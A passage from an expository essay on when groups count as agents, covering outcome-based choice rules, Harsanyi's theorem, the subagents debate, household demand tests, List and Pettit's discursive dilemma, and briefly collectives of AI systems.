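A usable rule would let the guest distinguish the last apple from other apples without letting the rock make similar distinctions. One option is to restrict when value can arise. *A simple toy coherence theorem* attaches value only to the final state and sets all earlier rewards to zero. Without this restriction, one could make any behavior optimal by rewarding each step heavily enough to outweigh whatever comes later.

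Suppose the final state in the cousins' case is the next morning, with one cookie in each child's hand. Then sleeping and waking lead to the same outcome, because they differ only in how the night went (unless the children are tired, which the story does not mention). But counting only the final state as the outcome is too strict as a general rule. A runner who wants to win without cheating cares how she wins, and it would be odd to deny that she has a goal.

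Decision theorists have faced the same problem in defending expected utility theory, on which an agent should weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. In a case from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If outcomes are just sums of money, no assignment of utilities fits both preferences.

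They do fit if getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing. Suppose nothing is worth 0, one million 10, five million 12, and nothing after turning down a certain million −20. The certain million is then worth 10, and the first gamble 1.2 + 8.9 − 0.2 = 9.9. In the second choice, the chance of five million is worth 1.2 and the chance of one million 1.1. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) calls this the redefinition strategy. The strategy is tempting because the people whose choices it defends may not be making a mistake. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) tests it on Sen's examples as well as Allais's, and accepts that some of these counterexamples bear on how a rational person should choose.

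In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed the limit that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a reason to leave the last apple, so the guest may treat taking it as a different outcome from taking one of several. Regret is plausibly a reason to dread ending up with nothing after refusing a certain million. The commuter who refuses the tunnel may distinguish it from the bridge if tunnels frighten him. If he can give no reason, he may not distinguish them, and he is not choosing by outcomes.

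Broome's limit requires a view about which preferences are rational, so the test for choosing by outcomes is no longer purely formal. Anyone who thinks that every consistent preference is rational will allow every distinction, and the test will again exclude nothing. One could leave the descriptions alone and limit preferences instead. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours something like this for expected utility theory. He would keep the simple rule and constrain the utility function, though he allows that Mongin and Baccelli may be right that this is unworkable for models of regret. Constraining the utility function still requires someone to decide which differences an agent may care about.

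### The limit applied to the cousins

The equal payoffs mean that neither child cares whether both sleep or both wake. If Angelica hated sleeping through a chance to steal a cookie, both sleeping would be worth less than 1 to her, and this would be a different game. The payoffs already include everything the members care about, so their preferences give no reason to distinguish the two profiles.

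A defender could answer that Broome's test is about what it would be rational to prefer, whether or not anyone does prefer it. The children's grandmother would surely rather they slept, and she would have good reasons. Those reasons may be enough to make the outcomes different, but they favour sleeping, and the pair rejects the outcome in which both sleep. A reason to prefer waking would not help either, because when the sleeping child is the one who can steal, the pair rejects the outcome in which both wake.

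Voting looks more promising for the defender, because people have reasons to care about the margin. For example, a unanimous verdict is harder to challenge than a narrow one. If the margin is part of the outcome, the three judges who all prefer A pass the test, since the group accepts B's unanimous win and rejects its narrow ones. But the panel on which judge 3 prefers B still fails, because the margin is the same in AAB, which it accepts, and ABA, which it rejects. Telling these two cases apart requires recording which judge cast the losing vote, but each of these judges cares only about who wins.

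The remaining detail, whether somebody could gain by acting alone, does explain the pair's choices. People can have good reasons to care about this. Governments negotiating a treaty want terms that no party will be tempted to break, because a broken treaty harms them later. But the cousins' game lasts one night and has no later consequences, and neither child values an arrangement for its stability. If the pair values stability, it cares about something that neither of its members cares about. The joint choice rule can't be evidence of that, because it follows entirely from what Angelica and Tommy each want for themselves.

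## The view that a group which wastes no gain acts as one agent

The joint choice rule describes people who choose separately and cannot bind themselves. But many groups can make binding agreements, as business partners do with contracts and governments do with treaties that carry penalties. So one can reply to Nardo that members who can bargain, pay one another and enforce their agreements will not settle for a result when another would be better for all of them. On this view, a group that never wastes such a gain is, in effect, a single agent.

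The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is plausible. Suppose the points are money, and before playing, Row and Column sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 3. The game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Once both players sign the contract, each does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither ever pays the penalty. Both would want to sign, even without any generosity or concern for the other, because the contract raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. Anyone who expects the players to keep defecting has to explain what stops them from signing. There are good answers, such as separate cells or the lack of a court, but they are all obstacles to making a deal. If there are no such obstacles, it is hard to see why two people who both want more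 would fail to make one.

### Rules that pool the payoffs

A group like this needs a choice rule based on all the players' payoffs together. The total-payoff rule accepts the profiles with the largest sum. The Pareto rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, accepts a profile unless another is better for at least one player and worse for nobody. Under either rule, whether a profile is accepted depends only on its payoffs and those available elsewhere in the game. Two profiles with the same payoffs are therefore both accepted or both rejected, so both rules are outcome-based. Neither rule depends on who could move where, the factor that caused the trouble for Angelica and Tommy.

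Here is their game again:

| Profile | Payoffs | Total | Joint choice rule | Total-payoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both asleep | 1, 1 | 2 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Only Angelica awake | 2, 0 | 2 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Only Tommy awake | 0, 0 | 0 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Both awake | 1, 1 | 2 | Accepts | Accepts |

The Pareto rule accepts the same three profiles. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the total-payoff rule accepts only mutual cooperation, while the Pareto rule also accepts the profiles in which one player defects alone, since any change would leave the defector worse off. Capucci and colleagues' single chooser also picks mutual cooperation, and they call a profile with the largest total payoff "Hicks optimal".

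For the three judges who all prefer A, both rules accept every profile in which A wins and no others, although judges with this shared goal can still end up at BBB if they vote separately. (Pooling by majority vote is less safe, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

The babysitting game is still a problem for this view. Tommy would never accept an agreement that leaves him with nothing, because he gets 1 without one. Angelica would have to steal his cookie and then give it back, which returns them to 1, 1. One can repair the rule by requiring that nobody gets less than they would without an agreement. The rule then accepts only the two profiles worth 1, 1, and it remains outcome-based.

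The other difficulty is that the cousins waste nothing even when they choose separately, yet their joint choice rule still fails the outcome-based test. So an efficient result is not enough to make a pair choose by outcomes. Binding agreements help, because a promise to sleep would make both sleeping as acceptable to the cousins as both being awake. But both being awake needs no promise, so if enforcing one uses up even a crumb of cookie, they will again accept one profile and refuse the other. A defender can count the crumb as part of the payoffs, but then the two profiles no longer have the same outcome.

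### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding up payoffs is only one way to pool them, and it requires deciding how much each player's points count. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability, and it has three premises:

- Each member ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires.
- The group also ranks these lotteries as expected utility theory requires.
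- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. For two members, this is *U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *c*, with the same weights for every lottery. If the group also prefers any lottery that some members prefer and none opposes, all the weights can be positive.

The third premise makes the group's view of a lottery depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides which of two lotteries to hold, each member's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them, and the second premise requires the group's expected utility to be an average too. The same is true of weighted averages, however the coin is biased. The only formulas that preserve all these averages are weighted sums of the members' utilities plus a constant.

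Harsanyi's theorem is hard to use against Nardo because its second premise already assumes that the group maximises expected utility. The theorem describes what the group's utility function must look like if the group has one. Someone who doubts that two cousins form an agent will deny that they have a joint utility function.

Other objections to the premise have nothing to do with waste. The economist Peter Diamond objected that it leaves no room for fair chances. Suppose the cousins' grandmother has one cookie left. She thinks it would be equally good for Angelica or Tommy to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Many people would agree with her. Expected utility theory does not allow this preference, because under the theory a coin toss between two equally good results can't be better than both of them.

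A better argument for the weighted sum does not need the second premise. Suppose the members agree on one plan that covers everything they might face and can include coin tosses. A coin toss between two results gives their average as the expected payoff, so the set of expected payoffs the members can reach is convex, meaning it has no dents. Every efficient point in such a set maximises a weighted total for some choice of weights. In the original prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation maximises the weighted total as long as Row's share of the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, Row defecting alone gives a higher total, because 5 times Row's weight is then more than 3.

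This argument derives something like a group goal from efficiency alone, which Harsanyi's theorem does not do. But it finds weights for only one plan. If the group bargains again tomorrow, it may settle on different weights, and then its choices over the two days need not fit a single ranking.

### Committees and markets

In *Why Subagents* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that efficient systems often have no single ranking of outcomes. One of his examples is a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The first would veto swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second would veto the reverse. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings.

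The committee keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, so it isn't indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap them freely in either direction. Nobody can exploit the committee by leading it around a circle of trades and charging a little each time, because no trade that either member dislikes goes through. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided the preferences are not circular. The minimum number of members it needs is what mathematicians call the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for these pizzas.

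A market's choices can depend on who is rich, even with only two traders. Suppose a market contains 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice's utility is 2 log *p* + log *m*, where *p* and *m* are the peppers and mushrooms she owns, and Bob's is log *p* + 2 log *m*. An outsider offers to trade one pepper for one of the market's mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, he refuses and would make the opposite trade. The market starts with the same goods in both cases, so no ranking of total goods fits both responses. Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state.

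Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this uses the wrong outcomes. Alice gaining a pepper and Bob gaining a pepper are different outcomes, and the market may rank them differently. This is a redescription, but it is much easier to defend than the ones needed in the cousins' case, because Alice and Bob do care which of them gets the pepper.

Wentworth answered that gaps would still remain. Suppose the market gets two offers. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers overall and Bob would have lost nothing. Soares responded that competent traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, so that each ended up with one more pepper than before.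 He thinks that traders who value goods will look for side deals like this and fight for the right to make them.

Soares also believes that sufficiently clever agents could avoid wasting gains without using side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any loss, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect about $500,000 on average. The agreement works only if the one who stands to lose a dollar still accepts the offer after learning which one has come. Ordinary people can use contracts to ensure this, but Soares thinks that agents with a better decision theory would not need them.

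Wentworth raised the more basic problem that a person's utilities have no natural scale. Doubling all of Alice's numbers leaves her preferences the same but changes which option has the larger total. Soares agreed that the members' utility functions do not settle how to combine them, and said that one also needs to know something else about the members, such as what each considers fair. If he is right, a group's ranking depends partly on its members' ideas of fairness, so two groups whose members want exactly the same things could pursue different goals.

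### Contracts that fill the gaps

By 2023 Soares had persuaded Wentworth, who wrote *Why Not Subagents?* with David Lorell to retract part of his earlier argument. They use pizza again, and cast themselves as the committee. Each man's utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **David** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **John** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

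They start with cheese, and now and then somebody offers to replace whatever pizza they have with another. Either can veto. No utility function describes the pair. Neither topping wins between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If that meant that the toppings in each pair had equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would have equal utility as well, but both men prefer pepperoni. (The Pareto rule has gaps of the same kind, so it is outcome-based without being single-ranking.)

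To see how this leaves them worse off, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of evening. On the first, they are offered mushroom and then anchovy. They take the mushroom, and John vetoes the anchovy. On the second, they are offered anchovy and then pepperoni. They take the anchovy, and David vetoes the pepperoni. David gets 1 on the first kind of evening and 3 on the second, for an average of 2. John gets 2 and 1, for an average of 1.5.

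Now suppose they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over anchovy and David gives up his over pepperoni. They get anchovy on the first kind of evening and pepperoni on the second. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. The contract also fills the gaps in the pair's preferences, which are now sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, in that order.

But if the second kind of evening is three times as likely as the first, the contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would give up his anchovy so often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw. When John and David sign, the draw decides whether David gives up his veto, with a probability of one third that he does. They then get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on a quarter of all evenings. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

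Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works whenever preferences have this kind of gap, and that preferences without one fit a utility function. A group that keeps signing improvements will therefore stop only once it has a single ranking. They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a proof, and name several ways it might fail. Bargaining could break down. The members look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, which is odd. And if the two men disagree about which evenings are likely, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. They suggest that bets or insurance might help then. Each man would expect to gain from a bet, but it would also move wealth to whoever predicted better, and the pair's later choices would depend on who that was.

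Markets may be leaving some of these gains unclaimed. *Why Not Subagents?* says that if real markets have no single ranking, a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging the missing contracts. This may be true, but finding the parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them might cost more than the contracts are worth. The market would then have no single ranking, and a third party could not profit by arranging the contracts.

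The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*. He says that the argument considers only one way to decide with incomplete preferences, in which a member vetoes any trade to something he ranks lower than what he has now. A committee that looked further ahead could avoid waste without filling the gaps. The example with equally likely evenings bears him out, at least in part. There are four plans, depending on whether the pair accepts the second offer on each kind of evening:

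| Plan | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both second offers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only the anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only the pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both | 2.5 | 2 |

The veto rule leads to the first plan, which is worse for both men than the last. But the committee could avoid waste by ruling out only the first plan. It does not need to rank the other three, since switching from any one of them to another would help one man and hurt the other.

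Wentworth and Lorell have a response to this. If the committee follows the second plan one year and the third plan the next, David averages 2.25 and John 1.75 over the two years. Accepting both offers every year would have given them averages of 2.5 and 2. Switching between plans is therefore wasteful too, if David and John could have agreed on both years at the start. If they could not, each year's plan may be efficient when they choose it. Efficiency therefore pushes a group more strongly towards a single ranking when its members can settle more of the future in advance.

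### What markets buy

Economists have ways to test for a single ranking from purchases alone. Suppose the price of tea rises slightly, and a shopper gets just enough extra income to afford what she bought before. She may now buy more coffee. If she maximises one ranking, the effect on her coffee purchases of a penny on tea is the same as the effect on her tea purchases of a penny on coffee, again with compensation. The table of all such effects is the Slutsky matrix, after the economist Eugen Slutsky. Its entry for good *i* and price *j* is

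*S*ᵢⱼ = ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*m*,

where *x* stands for quantities bought, *p* for prices and *m* for income. The second term is the compensation. For a single maximiser the matrix is symmetric, meaning that *S*ᵢⱼ = *S*ⱼᵢ for every pair of goods.

*What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012), a history of this research, describes how economists first asked when an individual's demand could have come from maximising a ranking, and then asked the same about a whole market. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu answered the second question in the 1970s by studying excess demand, which is what people want to buy at given prices minus what they want to sell. In a market of maximisers, excess demand has no jumps as prices change. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price and every income makes no difference. Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they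 buy with what they sell. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem shows that, leaving aside prices close to zero, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some market whose consumers all maximise. The market's demand can therefore lack the symmetry of an individual's demand, and the market may have several equilibria or unstable ones.

This is a serious problem for the idea that efficiency produces a single agent, because under the usual textbook conditions a competitive market is efficient, meaning that no remaining trade would help someone and harm nobody. Soares could repeat that total purchases are the wrong thing to look at, since they ignore who gets what. With ordinary diminishing returns, the distribution of goods at any such equilibrium does maximise a weighted total of the traders' utilities. But the weights depend on prices. When peppers become more expensive,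 people with peppers to sell get richer, and their utilities get more weight.

The theorem shows what is possible if we can choose any tastes and any distribution of wealth, so it does not show how irregular actual markets are. If everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, for example, total demand would not depend on who had the money, and the market would buy as one consumer would. The theorem does not establish how close real people come to this.

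### What couples buy

Households are a better test, since couples can talk, make deals and punish each other for breaking them. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, assume only that the result is efficient, however the couple settles its disagreements.

An efficient couple acts as though it maximised *μu*₁ + (1 − *μ*)*u*₂, where *μ* is the weight on the first partner's utility. However, *μ* may change with prices and incomes. If the first partner's wage rises, she would manage better on her own, and the second partner may have to give her more to keep her happy. Suppose one way of spending their money is worth 4 to her and 1 to him, and another is worth 1 to her and 4 to him. If her weight is 0.6, the first option scores 2.8 and the second 2.2, so they choose the first. If her weight is 0.4, the scores are reversed and they choose the second. Neither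 choice wastes anything, but if both options are affordable in both cases, no fixed ranking explains the two choices.

This has a consequence that one can look for in spending data. A price change affects what a couple buys in two ways. With the weight held fixed, the couple is a single maximiser, so this part of the effect is symmetric. The price change can also shift the weight. There is only one weight to shift, so whichever price moves it, purchases respond in the same proportions. Together these give

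*S*ᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ,

where Σ is symmetric, *a*ᵢ is how much purchases of good *i* respond to the weight, and *b*ⱼ is how much the weight responds to the price of good *j*, after compensation. In the language of matrices, the couple's Slutsky matrix is a symmetric matrix plus one of rank at most one. A test of this needs data on at least five goods, because with four or fewer the condition always holds. Each further member brings another weight and another term like *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, so larger groups are less restricted, until one arrives at something like the near-total freedom of market demand.

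Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on a series of surveys of household spending in Canada:

| Test | People living alone | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, as for a single maximiser | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Only total income matters, not who receives it | Does not apply | Rejected |
| The weaker conditions for an efficient couple | Does not apply | Not rejected |

Symmetry did not fail for people living alone, so its failure for couples seems to have something to do with there being two people. If it had failed for both, the likeliest explanation would have been a problem with the data or the demand equations. The result on income also suggests that couples do not have one fixed ranking, since a couple that did would spend a given total the same way whoever earned it. The evidence that couples are efficient is weaker, because the conditions for efficiency are easier to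 meet than symmetry, and failing to reject them does not show that couples leave no gains unclaimed.

Some households leave gains unclaimed. The economist Christopher Udry found that families in Burkina Faso farm plots less intensively when a woman controls them than when a man does, other things being equal. If each extra unit of labour or fertiliser adds less to a plot's harvest than the one before, such a family could grow more by moving some from the man's plots to the woman's. Family members live together and know each other well, so being able to talk and make deals isn't always enough for a group to claim every gain.

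A couple that wastes nothing at today's prices may still not act as one agent over time. To do so, the partners would have to agree on how much weight to give each partner's interests before they knew future prices and wages, and then keep to those weights even if one partner's wage doubled. Efficiency at each moment ensures only that no other available outcome is one both partners would prefer. Their ranking of outcomes can still change whenever their bargaining positions do.

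## The view that only organised groups are agents

Even an efficient couple need not keep to one set of aims. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group becomes an agent when its members organise themselves to form beliefs and aims as a group, and to keep these consistent. Companies, governments, churches and universities do this. Two prisoners in separate cells don't, and neither do Angelica and Tommy, so on this view it is unsurprising when they reach a result that nobody was pursuing.

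### What makes something an agent

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) defines an agent in a way that can apply to people, groups and machines. The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, sets out its three conditions:

- The agent has states that represent how things are, such as beliefs.
- It has states that motivate it, such as desires or preferences.
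- It can process these states and act on them.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024), which discusses the ethics of AI, quotes the third condition, that an agent acts on its environment "whenever that environment fails to match a motivating specification". List and Pettit give the example of a simple robot whose camera registers a fallen bottle, whose program calls for upright bottles, and whose arm then stands the bottle up. That is enough to satisfy the definition, and *Beyond Personhood* notes that many AI systems seem to satisfy it too. But the robot's states have to be reasonably consistent. If its program called for the same bottle to be both upright and on its side, nothing the robot did could achieve that.

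Angelica believes that Tommy might be asleep, and she wants his cookie. Tommy has his own beliefs and wants. But the two children have no way of combining these into a belief or an aim of the pair, so their both being awake is just the combined result of their separate plans. Someone who holds List and Pettit's view can therefore accept Nardo's calculation and deny that it is about an agent. If that view is right, a definition of agency does not have to cover the cousins. It still has to cover organised groups, and organising a group is harder than letting its members vote.

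### A majority that contradicts itself

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the difficulty in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if two things are true: there was a valid contract (p), and the defendant's behaviour breached it (q). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a case in which three judges disagree like this:

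| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because different judges make up the majorities for p and for q, and only judge 1 belongs to both. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

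A group can adopt inconsistent positions without ever voting on all the questions at once. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting anything else. If it has also ruled out borrowing, it now has a programme that no government could carry out, even if every member had a workable budget in mind. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with declared purposes will face this problem, and that it has to reason as a group to solve it because good reasoning by each member is not enough.

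### The 2002 theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They asked for a procedure that takes the members' judgments and returns judgments for the group. The group's judgments should be complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). They also placed three conditions on the procedure:

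- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** it gives the same result if members swap judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

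The theorem is that no procedure can do all this for a group of two or more people who have to judge p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

The judges' votes are enough to prove the result for three people. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it accepts all three or none of them. It can't accept all three, because p and q together contradict "not both p and q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which entails p, but it hasn't accepted p. Either way, the court breaks one of the requirements.

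For a larger odd number of people, we can add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so all three still have equal support. With an even number, half the members can accept "p and q" and half its negation, and the group would have to accept both or neither.

Any consistent group must therefore give something up. It could give up completeness by requiring more than a bare majority. With three questions, a threshold above two thirds rules out inconsistency, but no answer in the judges' case has that much support, so the court would have no opinion on any question. The group could give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or it could rely on its members' disagreements taking a simple form. If an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yeses are on one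 side and all the noes on the other, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, who is consistent. The three judges cannot stand in such a line. Only judge 1 thinks the defendant is liable, so judge 1 would have to be at one end, and the judge in the middle would then say no to either p or q while the judges on both sides said yes.

### Deciding the premises first

The most practical repair is to give up systematicity. The court votes only on p and q, then draws the conclusion that follows. In the example, it finds a valid contract and a breach, so it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

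A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss:

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
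| **Worker 1** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Worker 2** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Worker 3** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers decide the premises first, the company gives up the rise. Each of its reasons has the support of two workers, but no single worker accepts them all. The company's opinion still depends entirely on what its members think, but about the premises rather than the pay rise.

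This is List and Pettit's main evidence that a group can have a mind of its own, but it also shows that an organised group can still reach a result its members oppose. Each worker would vote to keep the rise, but they lose it because they decide together and have chosen to put consistency first. The prisoners get an outcome neither wants because they have no way of deciding together.

The members' judgments don't determine how to restore consistency, either. The court could keep the majority's verdict that the defendant is not liable and its finding of a valid contract, and infer that there was no breach. Or it could keep the verdict and the finding of a breach, and infer that there was no contract. List and Pettit accept that nothing marks propositions as premises or conclusions, and that people will often disagree about which are which. Two courts with the same judges and the same opinions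 could therefore reach different verdicts if their rules of procedure differ.

Judges who care about the verdict also have a reason to misreport what they think. Judge 2 believes that there was a contract but no breach. If the other two vote honestly, she can make the court find for the defendant by voting that there was no contract. So if the judges care only about the verdict, the honest votes are not an equilibrium, and the judges are playing the same kind of game that Nardo analyses.

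In the contest where all three judges prefer A, the joint choice rule accepts some profiles of votes that elect B and rejects others. But List and Pettit's view suggests that if the panel is an agent, it chooses the winner, and the individual votes are only part of how it does so. An organised group that fails Nardo's test on profiles of votes may therefore still pass it on the group's own options.

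### Majorities that go round in a circle

Preferences cause similar trouble. In a pattern named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, three friends are choosing between restaurants A, B and C:

| | Ranking, best first | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friend 1** | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Friend 2** | C, A, B | Yes | No | No |
| **Friend 3** | B, C, A | No | Yes | No |
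| **Majority** | | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers match the judges' answers about the contract. A majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, so a consistent ranking would put A above C, but a majority prefers C to A. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), a later paper with the same main title as the first, compares their theorem with established results about combining preferences. The best known is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a few plausible conditions and always produce a consistent ranking for the group.

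Suppose the friends decide between any two bookings by majority vote. If both bookings are for restaurant A, one made by phone and the other online, none of the friends cares which they use, so the group accepts either. If the bookings are for different restaurants, the vote depends only on the restaurants. The group's choice rule is therefore outcome-based, but it isn't single-ranking, because a ranking would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

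The friends' failure differs from the cousins' because it arises only when the friends compare unequal outcomes. A group's lack of a single ranking therefore does not show that its choices depend on something besides outcomes.

This trouble can cost the friends money. If they have a table at A, a majority will pay a small fee to move it to C, another majority will pay to move from C to B, and a third will pay to move from B back to A. They end up where they started, having paid three fees. Vetoes like those on Wentworth's pizza committee would prevent this, because somebody objects to each move.

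The friends also have no obvious choice when all three restaurants are available, since each loses to one of the others. They could vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, and they would go to C. If they start with B and C, they go to A, and if they start with A and C, they go to B. Fixing the order in advance would let them choose a restaurant, but it wouldn't give them a ranking, because a group that always puts A against B first will choose C from all three but B when only B and C are open. List and Pettit's definition requires enough consistency to act, which is less than a single ranking requires, and an organised group may have only that much.

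### Whether a procedure is enough

Pauer-Studer objects that List and Pettit describe the mechanisms of agency but not the agent. Unlike a robot, which has no say in its program, a group has to choose its procedure, and it needs reasons for choosing, for example, to decide the premises first rather than vote only on conclusions. List and Pettit accept that groups need to reflect and reason in this way. But Pauer-Studer objects that they add these abilities to a definition that would count a mere mechanism as an agent, without explaining how the abilities fit with the definition. In her view, a procedure is a means to the agent's ends, so the agent must already exist to judge whether the procedure suits it.

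Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a related puzzle about Pettit's account. On that account, a set of people becomes an agent by starting to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could take that step as a group without already being one. One answer is that they take it as individuals, just as three people can each sign a partnership agreement before the partnership exists. This explains how a group starts, but it doesn't answer Pauer-Studer's question about what makes some procedures right for a group and others wrong.

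Her own answer draws on the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who think that anything must meet certain standards to count as an agent, just as a building must have walls and a roof to count as a house. For Velleman, the standard is that agents try to do what makes sense to them. Pauer-Studer adds that what makes sense for a group depends on its constitution, which says whether it is a company, a church or a trade union and what it stands for. She argues that a firm fails this standard if it promises to respect workers' rights and then moves production to places where it can exploit workers. She thinks the accounting firm Arthur Andersen also failed it when it split into two branches that competed with each other.

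These examples seem to show groups acting badly as agents, since a hypocritical firm still signs leases and sells goods. But her account matters for the question about outcomes, because a constitution can rule out ways of reaching an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Suppose a charity's charter forbids it to take money from tobacco companies. If a tobacco company and a bakery offer it the same sum, it accepts only the bakery's. If the outcome is the money raised, the charity fails the outcome-based test, though it has as good a claim to be an agent as any group does. One can reply that taking tobacco money is a different outcome, and the charter gives a reason for saying so that was missing in the cousins' case.

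### Whether group agents are fictions

A sceptic might say that "the company decided" is only shorthand for what its members decided. List and Pettit reject two simple accounts of a group's mind. One gives the group a life of its own, separate from its members, which they find mysterious. The other treats the group as people who have authorised a spokesperson. But a spokesperson who reports the majority's view on each question may make contradictory statements. If the spokesperson instead reports what the workers' company has concluded about the pay rise, that is an opinion no worker holds.

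In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit also argues that although we can recognise an agent by how it copes with its physical surroundings or by how it deals with other agents, in practice only the second kind of evidence can establish that a group is one. The groups we recognise as agents can make contracts and commitments, and he concludes that they are agents in their own right rather than fronts for individuals. A supplier who signs a contract with a company expects it to pay even if every director has since left. Nobody could make such a contract with Angelica and Tommy as a pair, because the pair has no way of agreeing to anything.

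This shows that a sceptic needs the rules for combining members' votes as well as the members' opinions. It doesn't refute a sceptic who describes both each member's votes and the rules, since that description leaves nothing out. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, also requires people to pursue shared goals across varied scenarios, so a group that agreed on one decision and then broke up would not qualify.

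### Groups of AI systems

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider how AI might develop from roughly human-level systems to systems more capable than large human organisations. One of their four routes is through large collectives of AI systems, which might form group agents in List and Pettit's sense, such as automated corporations. They also describe economies of AI systems in which each system follows its own incentives and prices coordinate their activity. They suggest that either arrangement might be far more capable than any of its members. If so, a collective could become superintelligent without being a group agent, since an economy can allocate resources well with no shared beliefs or aims.

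Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems could centralise more easily than people, because they can exchange information very quickly. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee. In the extreme case, all the members of a group would be copies of one system.

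## The view that a group is an agent when treating it as one predicts it

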